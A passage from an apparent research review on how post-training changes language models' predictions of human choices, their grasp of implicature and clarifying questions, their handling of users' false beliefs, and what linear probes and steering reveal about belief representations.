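| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
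| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81–13 | too few distinct situations | not reported as one figure |

Base models won 213 to 22 overall, nearly 10 to 1, but that ratio depends partly on which comparisons the researchers kept. They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the valid decision words, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without the filter, base models won 380 to 100. The pairs also aren't independent tests, since 32 of them come from the Qwen family. The advantage is still large, and it doesn't depend on giving the two models different formats. Base models won about 5 to 1 when both models got the same plain text, and again when both got the tuned model's chat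 template. The researchers couldn't test looser prompts, such as one ending in "Answer:", because base models then put too little probability on the decision words.

Overconfidence is a poor explanation here, because correlation is much less sensitive than a likelihood score to how extreme the probabilities are. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between predictions and people's decisions in the bargaining game was 0.39 before tuning and −0.27 after. The tuned model tended to predict acceptance of offers that people rejected.

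Tuned models predicted people's choices better when those people had no history with each other. They won 57 comparisons to 14 on one-shot games, in which people make a single choice, and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. They also won more of the first-round comparisons in all three games where the researchers could test this, though only the bargaining result is statistically significant.

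### Do tuned models expect people to behave as they should?

Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to a normative bias, in which tuned models predict what people ought to do instead of what they do. Preference training rewards replies that judges approve of, and judges tend to approve of fairness, cooperation and good sense. People often behave roughly that way in the first round of a game, but after a few rounds they bluff, punish and retaliate.

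The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect something like this. When RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible tuned model gives each response *x* a probability proportional to *p*_base(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β), where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model correctly predicts a 60/40 split between options A and B, and the reward for A is higher by 2.5β, the tuned model will predict about 95/5, like the overconfident model in the example above. If the reward favors B by the same amount, the tuned model will predict about 11/89 and get the majority wrong. One mechanism could therefore produce both exaggerated and mistaken predictions, provided that rewarding the model's own replies also affects what it expects of other people.

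The evidence from one-shot games needs checking before anyone relies on it. People's choices in these games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and base models' at 0.28. These figures seem supportive, but the paper's pair-by-pair results show almost no correlation between either kind of model and human choices, with no value above 0.16. Such low values are hard to reconcile with the rule of dropping pairs in which neither model reached 0.3.

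The lottery results don't have this problem, but they suggest a different explanation. Most of the base models' 28 wins came from the Qwen family, whose larger base models were already good at the task. Qwen2-72B's correlation with human choices fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after tuning. The tuned models gained most where the base model had done badly, as with Yi-1.5-34B, whose correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.74. A gain that large looks more like the result of learning to follow the question than of learning a norm for how people should gamble.

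The Psych-201 results only partly fit the normative account. Binz and colleagues found a loss in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives average losses for three types: 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. A normative bias would explain the loss on reasoning, where people make mistakes and training rewards correct answers. But it should cause the largest loss in economic games, where people bluff and retaliate, and those show the smallest of the three. The psycholinguistic tasks include free word association and judgments of how similar two words are, where there is hardly any norm to favor. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models fit these tasks especially well because they are models of language,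 which leaves the most room for a loss.

A training experiment shows that a model can get worse at predicting what people write without becoming biased towards any norm. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) further trained two already tuned models on answers that people had written on Reddit and StackExchange. Some versions learned from every answer to a question equally, and others gave more weight to the answers that readers had voted for. The unequally weighted versions assigned a lower likelihood to new human answers than the equally weighted ones did. The same happened when the team favored unpopular answers, and in all 40 runs with randomly shuffled weights, because people's answers form a distribution and any unequal weighting pulls the model away from it. DPO on pairs of human-written answers also lowered the likelihood, in all four combinations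 of model and website.

Tuning a model on arbitrary preferences would also lower the likelihood, so a drop is weak evidence of a normative bias. But arbitrary preferences wouldn't make tuned models better at predicting lottery choices, or make them expect people to accept offers that people actually reject. Tuning therefore seems to shift predictions in a particular direction, at least in games.

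Post-training might also make models worse at using a person's history. That would explain why tuned models lead in first rounds and then fall behind, and it could explain why the two datasets seem to give conflicting results on gambles. Shapira and colleagues showed each lottery on its own and compared the model's probability with the share of people who chose each side. In Psych-201, the model predicts what one particular person will do next, given everything they have done so far. Tuned models could be good at the first task and bad at the second. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among their open questions. A version of Asano and colleagues' test could settle it by giving a base model and its tuned version the right person's record, a stranger's record or none, and measuring which model's predictions improve more with the right person's record.

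### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (acting on those predictions), because good predictions are of little use to an assistant that doesn't act on them. In their Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment, chat tuning made Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, slightly worse at predicting its scripted partner. Its play appeared to improve, but that could be due to chance.

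The researchers measure play by regret, the reward from the best possible play minus the reward the model earned. The 95% intervals for regret per round run from 0.90 to 1.04 for the base model and from 0.72 to 1.00 for the tuned one. If each model had played the winning reply to the move it predicted, regret would have been 0.048 for the base model and 0.119 for the tuned one. Tuning made the predictions worse, but neither model was using its predictions to choose its moves.

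Even when the researchers told the tuned Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.238, compared with 0.083 for a simple program that started with no information and kept a table of results.

A reasoning model showed the opposite pattern, acting well but predicting poorly. This 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), had a regret of only 0.074, lower than the table-keeping program's. Yet it predicted its partner's next move correctly only 63.7% of the time, and acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544. It must have been using information about its partner that the prediction prompt didn't elicit. Its success didn't extend to a partner that reacted to its moves, against which its regret rose to 0.906. The study didn't include its base model.

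Binz and colleagues found a loss of 0.14 in reasoning models, but the models had no chance to reason before answering, as in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' false-belief tests. This is a reason for caution about the result.

### From participants to users

In all the matched comparisons in this section, the model's task is to continue a record of someone's behaviour. Recognizing what a message suggests about its sender is a different skill, so the drop in prediction could mean either that post-training erased the model's representations of users' unstated states or that it changed how the model expresses them.

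One of Shapira and colleagues' controls makes the mildest version of this idea less likely, which is that the tuned models were just answering for themselves, choosing what a good assistant would choose. Even when the prompt told them to predict what a participant had decided, base models still outperformed them 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) comes closer to testing how well models read people. It compares current frontier models' estimates of people's traits and feelings, such as anxiety and depression, with what those people reported about themselves. The average correlations were between 0.32 and 0.35, while Chiron, a model the team trained specifically for this, reached 0.39. Because special training helped so little, much of the difficulty probably lies in the evidence, since what people write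 reveals only part of how they feel. The gap was wider when the models predicted how individuals would answer new questions, with the frontier models scoring between 0.393 and 0.418 and Chiron 0.504. Here the general-purpose models seem to miss information they could have used. The comparison doesn't include their base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training is the cause.

If tuned models do predict that people will behave sensibly, this could have practical effects on users that are hard to spot. Suppose the assistant tells the person with the mole to see a doctor if it changes. That is good advice for someone who will go, but someone who has been putting off the appointment for a year might need a different reply, perhaps one that asks what is stopping them. A model that assumes sensible behaviour may be less likely to ask. The message about the mole doesn't show which kind of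 person sent it, but their behaviour over a longer conversation might.

If tuned models make less use of an interaction's history, that would matter even more. In a long conversation, as in the later rounds of a game, what someone has already said and done is the best guide to what they want now. Tuned models did worst in those later rounds. Their gains on false-belief tests don't show that they can use a long history, because the stories in those tests are short and contain everything needed to reach the right answer. But none of these studies compared a base model with its tuned version on a user's own conversation, and a model that inferred what the user needed could still fail to act on it.

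## Unstated meaning and needs in conversation

A tuned model could be worse than its base model at predicting people's choices and still be better at working out what they mean. In conversation, people imply answers, build requests on mistaken assumptions, and leave out details a helper would need. Tests of whether a model can handle these cases are much closer to real use than a bargaining game is.

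Tuned models usually understand implied answers at least as well as their base models in studies that compare the two. However, preference training seems to make models worse at judging when to ask a question. Nearly all the research on mistaken assumptions tests only tuned models. These models often fail to apply what they can infer, but without base models for comparison, it is unclear whether post-training is the cause.

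### Implied answers

Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he replies, "I have to work." Linguists call the unstated "no" an implicature. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 such exchanges, each in two versions, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". A model was correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would give 50%.

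Without solved examples, the base models of the time scored about 60% at best, while most of the tuned models scored above 70% and GPT-4 reached 81.8%. The only clean comparison is between Cohere's 52-billion-parameter "command" model and the base model the company tuned to make it. Without examples, the tuned model scored 60.2% and the base model 58.5%. With five examples in the prompt, they scored 75.4% and 65.1%. The tuned model's score didn't fall when the examples had random answers, so the examples probably helped by showing it the format, and it could apparently already interpret the replies without them.

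Base models have since caught up with many of those tuned models, so pretraining alone now produces much of the ability that only tuned models showed in 2022. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reran the test without examples. The OLMo 2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the same skill through post-training. They gave every checkpoint the same four solved examples and did not let it reason before answering. The table also includes a separate test on the word "some".

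| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied yes or no, OLMo 2 7B | 69.8% | 73.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Implied yes or no, OLMo 3 Think | 67.0% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| "Some" taken to mean "not all", OLMo 2 7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| "Some" taken to mean "not all", OLMo 3 Think | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |

OLMo 3 gained almost ten points on implied answers during SFT and kept most of that gain in later training. OLMo 2's score ended up where it had started. When developers skipped SFT and trained the OLMo 3 base model directly on mathematics with rewards, its score hardly changed (67.7%), so the gain probably came from the example replies used in SFT. None of the tuned checkpoints in the study scored clearly below its base model on this test.

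### Explaining what someone meant

Tuning seems to help far more when models explain a speaker's intention in their own words. In one of Yu and colleagues' 1,300 items, a coworker asks "Are you going to the gym?" and gets the reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker meant by the reply and why someone might choose it over a plainer answer. GPT-4.1 then compared the models' explanations with reference explanations that GPT-4o wrote and people checked.

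All six models trained with SFT and DPO beat their base models in at least 80% of comparisons, with OLMo 2 7B winning 89%. SFT alone had a less consistent effect, and the 32B base model beat its SFT version 57% to 43%.

The same model, OLMo 2 7B, gained less than a point on implied answers between pretraining and DPO. This suggests that DPO mostly improved how well it puts an interpretation into words. But a yes-or-no test is coarse and could miss progress with irony or politeness. The judge and the references both came from OpenAI's tuned models, which may bias the scores toward explanations written in an assistant's style. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge, but they may also prefer a fluent explanation to an equally perceptive but clumsy one.

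### When "some" stops meaning "not all"

If a user writes "Some of my moles have changed", most listeners will infer that others haven't, though the sentence would still be literally true if all of them had. Kou and colleagues asked models whether a speaker who uses "some" believes "not all". In both OLMo models, tuning made the literal reading more common.

Which training stage causes most of the change depends on the recipe. In OLMo 3, it was SFT on written-out reasoning. In Tülu 3 8B, it was DPO, which cut the "not all" reading from 46.2% to 14.1%. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, that reading instead rose from 41.0% to 85.9%. Both readings are acceptable, but a model that favors the literal one will more often miss what an ordinary user meant.

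Letting a model reason before it answers tends to have a similar effect. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open reasoning models more literal about "some", "or" or both. To see when this happens, the team cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer. The model chose "not all" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after its full reasoning. In about two-thirds of cases, it gave the "not all" answer at some early point and the literal answer at the end.

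So the model can make the everyday inference, but its further reasoning leads it to reject that inference. This is hard to reconcile with erasure, although forcing an early answer is itself an intervention and doesn't directly show how the model had understood the sentence.

Reasoning helped where the meaning depends on the situation, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on another set of indirect answers by 17.5 percentage points. The false-belief and prediction studies that did not let reasoning models reason may therefore have underestimated those models. But the results for "some" suggest that more reasoning may not always bring a model closer to what the user meant.

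### Asking when a message is unclear

Sometimes a message doesn't contain enough to show what a person needs, and a good listener asks. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 online conversations in which one crowd worker sought emotional support and another gave it. For each message the supporter wrote, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write one from the same preceding conversation. Supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5. Supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

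An assistant that asks about everything is tiresome, so the researchers also measured whether models asked questions in the same places as people. They used Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They trained the base model Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, and tested ten checkpoints from each stage.

SFT had no detectable effect on agreement, but agreement fell as DPO went on. The correlation between the amount of DPO and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for simple acknowledgements such as "I see". In a separate set of 7-billion-parameter models trained on human preferences, κ fell by about 40% after either DPO or RLHF.

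The changes in frequency were more mixed. In Mistral, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages after SFT to 16.0% after DPO, acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifications stayed below 1%. DPO seems to have harmed the timing of the model's questions more than their frequency. The timing was also hard to fix with a prompt. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, it asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of messages, far more often than people did, and its agreement with people remained weak.

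The preference data is a likely cause. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. People or models that compare single replies tend to choose the one that answers, even if a question would have led to a better answer later. A model trained on those choices may detect unclear messages as well as it did before and still not ask.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that in logs of real chats, assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as people playing the assistant in a comparison dataset. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a language model and 3% with a human assistant, though the two groups had somewhat different tasks. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, perhaps as a substitute for finding out what the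 user wanted. All the models were tuned, so the study offers no comparison with untuned ones.

Preference training can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation, scores each possible question by the accuracy of the final answer, and uses DPO to favor the useful ones. In a human study, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training an assistant to clarify brought the results closer to what people wanted and used about 1,400 fewer tokens per round. So the damage Shaikh and colleagues measured probably comes from which replies the judges prefer rather than from DPO itself. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that answering clarifying questions makes people feel understood, so that they check the final answer less carefully.

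### Choosing between honesty and kindness

A reply also depends on how much weight a model gives to the listener's feelings. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a model of polite speech from cognitive science. In one scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the prompt gives the private rating of the person replying, from one to five stars. The language model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

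The model of polite speech gives each reply *u* a probability proportional to

exp(α[ω_inf·*U*_inf(*u*) + ω_soc·*U*_soc(*u*) + ω_pre·*U*_pre(*u*)]).

*U*_inf is higher when the listener can infer the true rating from the reply, and *U*_soc is higher when the reply implies a better rating. *U*_pre is higher when the reply makes the speaker seem to have the intended mix of honesty and kindness. This intended mix, φ, runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). The ω terms are the weights on these three goals, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. The researchers inferred the weights that best explain a language model's choices.

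They did this repeatedly during eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets, and two training algorithms (DPO and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset built to reward truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on informing the listener, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, increased the weight on the listener's feelings.

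The starting model mattered more than the dataset or the algorithm. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, whichever dataset it trained on, and the two didn't converge. Murthy and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the difference could also come from their developers' earlier post-training.

These runs test what a model has a speaker say when the prompt gives the relevant facts, not whether the model can infer that the baker is hoping for praise. They do show that preference training can quickly change how much honesty a model gives up for kindness, which would change its replies even if its information about the listener stayed the same.

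### Reluctance to name a state

The remaining studies test only tuned models, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training, but they are still useful for interpreting failures.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognizing indirect requests and false beliefs, but it did badly on faux pas stories, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In a standard example, a visitor tells a friend that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't provide enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether the visitor more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly.

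GPT-4 had made the inference but scored below people on the original question because it didn't commit to it in its answers. Llama 2, the less capable model, outscored people on that question, but further variations suggested that it was biased towards answering that someone didn't know something.

Scoring GPT-4's caution or a refusal as a wrong answer makes a change in what a model says look like a loss of what it represents. The study had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training caused the caution, though this is plausible because developers train assistants not to overstate what they know.

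Models also have particular trouble acknowledging that a user holds a false belief, even when the user has just stated it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The answer is yes, even if *p* is false. Newer models were correct on 95% of questions about someone else's false belief, but on only 62.6% of questions about the user's own. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false.

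One plausible explanation is that models respond to the false claim and overlook the question, as an assistant trained to correct mistakes might. The gap matters because users mostly express beliefs in the first person, while false-belief tests describe characters in the third. A model could do well on the example of David and his wine and still handle a user's own mistaken belief badly. If a user believes that only large moles are dangerous, an assistant should correct the claim, but it should also recognize that the user believes it and may have ignored a small mole.

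### Mistaken assumptions inside a request

Users often reveal a belief by taking it for granted. Someone who asks which cream will shrink a cancerous mole is assuming that a cream can. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in a set of cancer patients' questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models did slightly better than other models on questions about health, science and general knowledge, but still left 26–42% of false assumptions unchallenged.

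Missing knowledge explains only some of these failures. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tested models on 300 false claims, presented either alone or inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims presented alone and 10.0% of those inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so the models left some claims uncorrected because they were following that instruction.

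The team also found that Qwen3.5-9B's activations at the false claim were almost identical in the two settings. That is weak evidence that the model noticed the error both times, because the words of the claim were also identical. A steering experiment provides stronger evidence. Adding a direction that separates correcting from complying raised the rate of corrections from 0% to 58.2%, which suggests that the model often had the knowledge it needed. Its failure to correct the claim differs from going along with a user to please them, because the pressure comes from the task. The experiment also tests whether the model knows that a claim is false, which is easier than working out that this user believes it and why.

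*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that systems built to check a question's assumptions also reject true ones they can't verify. Most real questions rest on true assumptions, so correcting users more often could make such a system less useful overall.

### From inferring a belief to acting on it

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests separately whether models can infer what someone knows and whether they can apply that inference. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. Leading models could usually tell that Mary doesn't know about the mold, but were much less reliable at predicting that she would pay for the can or judging that paying was reasonable. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap in games between predicting and adapting, but here the models failed even to apply what they had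 inferred about Mary to another question about her.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether models apply such inferences when helping a user. In a typical case, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment, so following the instruction would not fix the error. The benchmark has 390 such cases, from software, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model wrote the users' mistaken beliefs, based on existing datasets.

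The researchers tested the model with and without an instruction to first infer the user's beliefs and background and then use them in its solution. The table gives solution scores averaged over the four domains (higher is better). The last column gives scores with ten turns of earlier conversation added.

| Model | Request only | Beliefs first | Beliefs first, with ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
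| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Every model improved on average when the prompt directed its attention to the user's beliefs, so models can evidently make inferences that a request alone doesn't bring out. Thinking for longer doesn't explain the gain, since a general instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score only to 26.0.

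However, the prompt to consider what the user believes may have hinted that the belief was worth checking, which would help on this test because all 390 users are mistaken. A fairer test would include users whose requests were sound and penalize the model for second-guessing them. Ruan and colleagues partly address this with another experiment, in which an accurate description of the user generally improved the models' solutions, while a description of a different user made them worse on average. What the model infers about the user therefore matters, as well as the reminder to infer it.

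The problem also occurs with real users. In an exploratory analysis of real coding sessions, the same team judged 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect, and the agents recognized this and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Further training can help, as the average solution score of Qwen3-8B, an already tuned model, rose from 31.6 to 41.1 with ten turns of conversation after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate inferences and good solutions.

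Poor use of inferences only partly explains the low scores. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol directly what the user believed, without any earlier conversation, it averaged only 45.6. In many cases the model may not have inferred the correct belief, because a single request is often consistent with several beliefs. In others, its activations may have contained information that neither the question nor the request brought out, and only examining the activations could reveal it.

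## Reading beliefs and user traits from a model's activations

Researchers use probes to look for inferences that don't appear in a model's answers. In the clearest comparison of base and tuned models, probes identified story characters' beliefs more accurately from the tuned models' activations, especially when the models were small. There is no similar comparison for users. The main studies of how models represent users examine only tuned models, so they show that these models carry information about the user but not whether post-training increased or reduced that information.

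### How a linear probe works

In one story from BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind tests that GPT-4 wrote from templates, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", which Noor would accept only if she saw the swap. To find out whether a model's activations contain Noor's view of the statement, researchers take four steps:

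1. They run the model on many stories and record the activations at the last token. At one layer of Llama-2-7B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*.
2. They label each case 1 if the main character would accept the statement and 0 if not.
3. On some of the stories, they fit *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the logistic function σ turns the total into a probability. They adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for cases labeled 1 and close to 0 for the rest.
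4. They test the probe on stories it wasn't trained on, counting any *p* above 0.5 as a prediction that the character would accept the statement.

They repeat this at every layer without changing the language model. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, high accuracy means the activations hold the information in an easily readable form.

Garg points out that activations can't contain more information about Noor than the text that produced them. For a given message, post-training can therefore only change how much of that information the model keeps and how easy it is to read.

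A probe with thousands of weights may memorize its training examples or pick up accidental patterns. To check for this, researchers use a control task, such as training a second probe on the same activations with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels are unrelated to the stories, so this probe should score about 50%. As another check, researchers keep only the few directions along which the activations vary most, called principal components, so the probe has far fewer weights to fit.

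These checks don't catch a probe that relies on wording. Garg therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the probe scores 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.95, the probe covers 86% of the gap between floor and ceiling when the floor is 0.60, but only 29% when the floor is 0.88. A base model and its tuned version read the same text, so they have the same floor and ceiling, and the wording can't easily explain a difference in their probe scores. The floor matters more for the claim that a model has a user model at all than for comparisons between the two versions.

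Even if a probe scores perfectly, the model may not use the information at that point in the text. Steele and colleagues found an example in a tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using their stories in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. A probe at the color word always identified correctly whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about reality. But when the team altered the part of the activations at that word that controls which color the model answers, answers about Anna's belief and answers about reality changed almost equally. The model selected between belief and reality later, at the end of the question.

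### Characters' beliefs before and after tuning

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, developed the method of probing for Noor's view. They trained probes on individual attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether the character would accept the statement and whether it was true. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict the character's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

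Zhu and colleagues then steered the model towards the pattern for false statements that the character believes. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Steering in a random direction changed almost nothing. The belief directions can therefore affect the model's answers. Both of the models they studied this way were tuned, so their work can't show what tuning did.

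In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed 12 models on the same kind of story, this time including base models. The 12 included four pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Three pairs were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and their chat versions, which had gone through SFT and RLHF. The fourth was Pythia-6.9B and a version with SFT only.

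The paper reports that tuning raised accuracy on the character's view by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B. These figures seem to come from the layer with the largest gap, because the gain for Llama-2-7B was 20.0 points when comparing the best probe from each model. The table shows these gains for the Llama-2 pairs and how often each model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly.

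| Llama-2 size | Gain in best probe after tuning | Inferring a belief from what the character saw, base → tuned | Predicting an action, base → tuned | Inferring a belief from an action, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +20.0 points | 44% → 55% | 44% → 37% | 44% → 55% |
| 13B | +11.2 points | 35% → 47% | 37% → 38% | 33% → 31% |
| 70B | +5.0 points | 78% → 56% | 48% → 52% | 32% → 52% |

The gain in probe accuracy holds for all three Llama-2 pairs but shrinks as the models get larger. Accuracy rose from the 60s to the 80s at 7 billion parameters, and from the high 80s to the low 90s at 70 billion. Probes with shuffled labels scored at chance, and a few principal components preserved most of the accuracy. The design of the stories also limits what a probe can get from wording. Noor accepts the almond-milk statement if she saw the swap and the oat-milk statement if she didn't, so a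 probe needs to combine what she saw with what the statement claims.

The Pythia result is much weaker evidence. The probe on the tuned 6.9B model was only about as accurate as the one on the 12B base model, which reached roughly 60%, so a gain of 26 points must have started from about 34% or lower. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute below-chance scores in early layers to overfitting. They also found Pythia's accuracy too low to distinguish clearly from the shuffled control. The evidence that tuning helps therefore comes mainly from three models by one developer, all released in 2023.

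Some of the Llama-2 gain may come from how the two kinds of model process the end of the prompt. A chat model may evaluate the final statement, while a base model only predicts the text that follows. If so, the base model could have the same information but not combine it at the last token, the only place the probe reads. Accuracy on the character's view did depend on the prompt. Adding ten random tokens or an unrelated second statement lowered it, and stating the character's initial belief raised it. Accuracy on what was actually true stayed high throughout.

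Better probe accuracy didn't reliably bring better answers. After tuning, the best probe on the 70B model was 5 points more accurate, but the model correctly inferred a character's belief from what the character saw in 56% of stories, down from 78%. It got better at inferring a belief from an action. The apparent improvement in the 7B model's answers probably means little. On both kinds of belief question, the base model was right 44% of the time and the tuned model 56%, whether the character's belief was true or false. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if one model always picked the first option and the other always picked the second.

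Steering corrected many of the wrong answers. The team averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong completions and added that direction to the models' activations as they answered. Accuracy at inferring a belief from what the character saw rose from 56% to 89% in the tuned 70B model and from 78% to 95% in its base model. The direction contains no information about the particular story, so the models must already have had at least some of the information they needed. But steering also improved answers to control stories in which nothing relevant changes, so it may make models more accurate in general, with no special effect on perspective-taking.

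### How tuning changes the route from activations to answers

Steele and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its tuned version using a more direct method than probing. They copied a small part of the activations from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. One part, called the value slot, held the color. A separate part, the router, determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or the real color.

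Both models had this arrangement. A slot the team identified from questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, and vice versa, at about 92% of full strength in each model. The method detected no difference between the slots in the base and tuned models. A few solved examples also got the base model to answer correctly, so the team concluded that, for simple beliefs like Anna's, "tuning changes what is elicited, not what is represented".

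Steele and colleagues did find one difference, in how the models represent beliefs that the text leaves unstated. Some stories say what a character believes, while others only say what she saw, so the model has to infer her belief. In base models, the part of the activations that controlled one kind of belief also controlled the other, at 74–97% of full strength. In the tuned Qwen model, the part that controlled stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at only 47%, though the part that controlled inferred beliefs still controlled stated ones at 89%. They suggest that tuning expanded the part of the representation involved in inferring a belief. If so, tuning would have improved the skill that matters most for users' unstated beliefs. However, a tuned OLMo 2 model didn't show the difference, so it may be specific to Qwen.

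On harder questions, tuning can greatly change a model's answers without adding an ability. When asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the tuned version 94%. But the base model's accuracy rose to at least 99% when it was prompted to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. The prompt did not include the rule for choosing the answer.

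Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training can either strengthen or weaken the connection between what a model represents and what it answers. He compared probes with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering *d′* (the distance between the average ratings of the two kinds of text, in standard deviations) by 0.34.

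The opposite happened with true and false statements, some of which contained a negation. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement was true. Several base models didn't use this information when they answered, and post-training corrected that. Neither task involves anyone's mental state, but the results show that when a tuned model's answers become less accurate, it doesn't necessarily represent less information. The 70B Llama-2 model's wrong answers about characters' beliefs may be another example.

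### Reading the user

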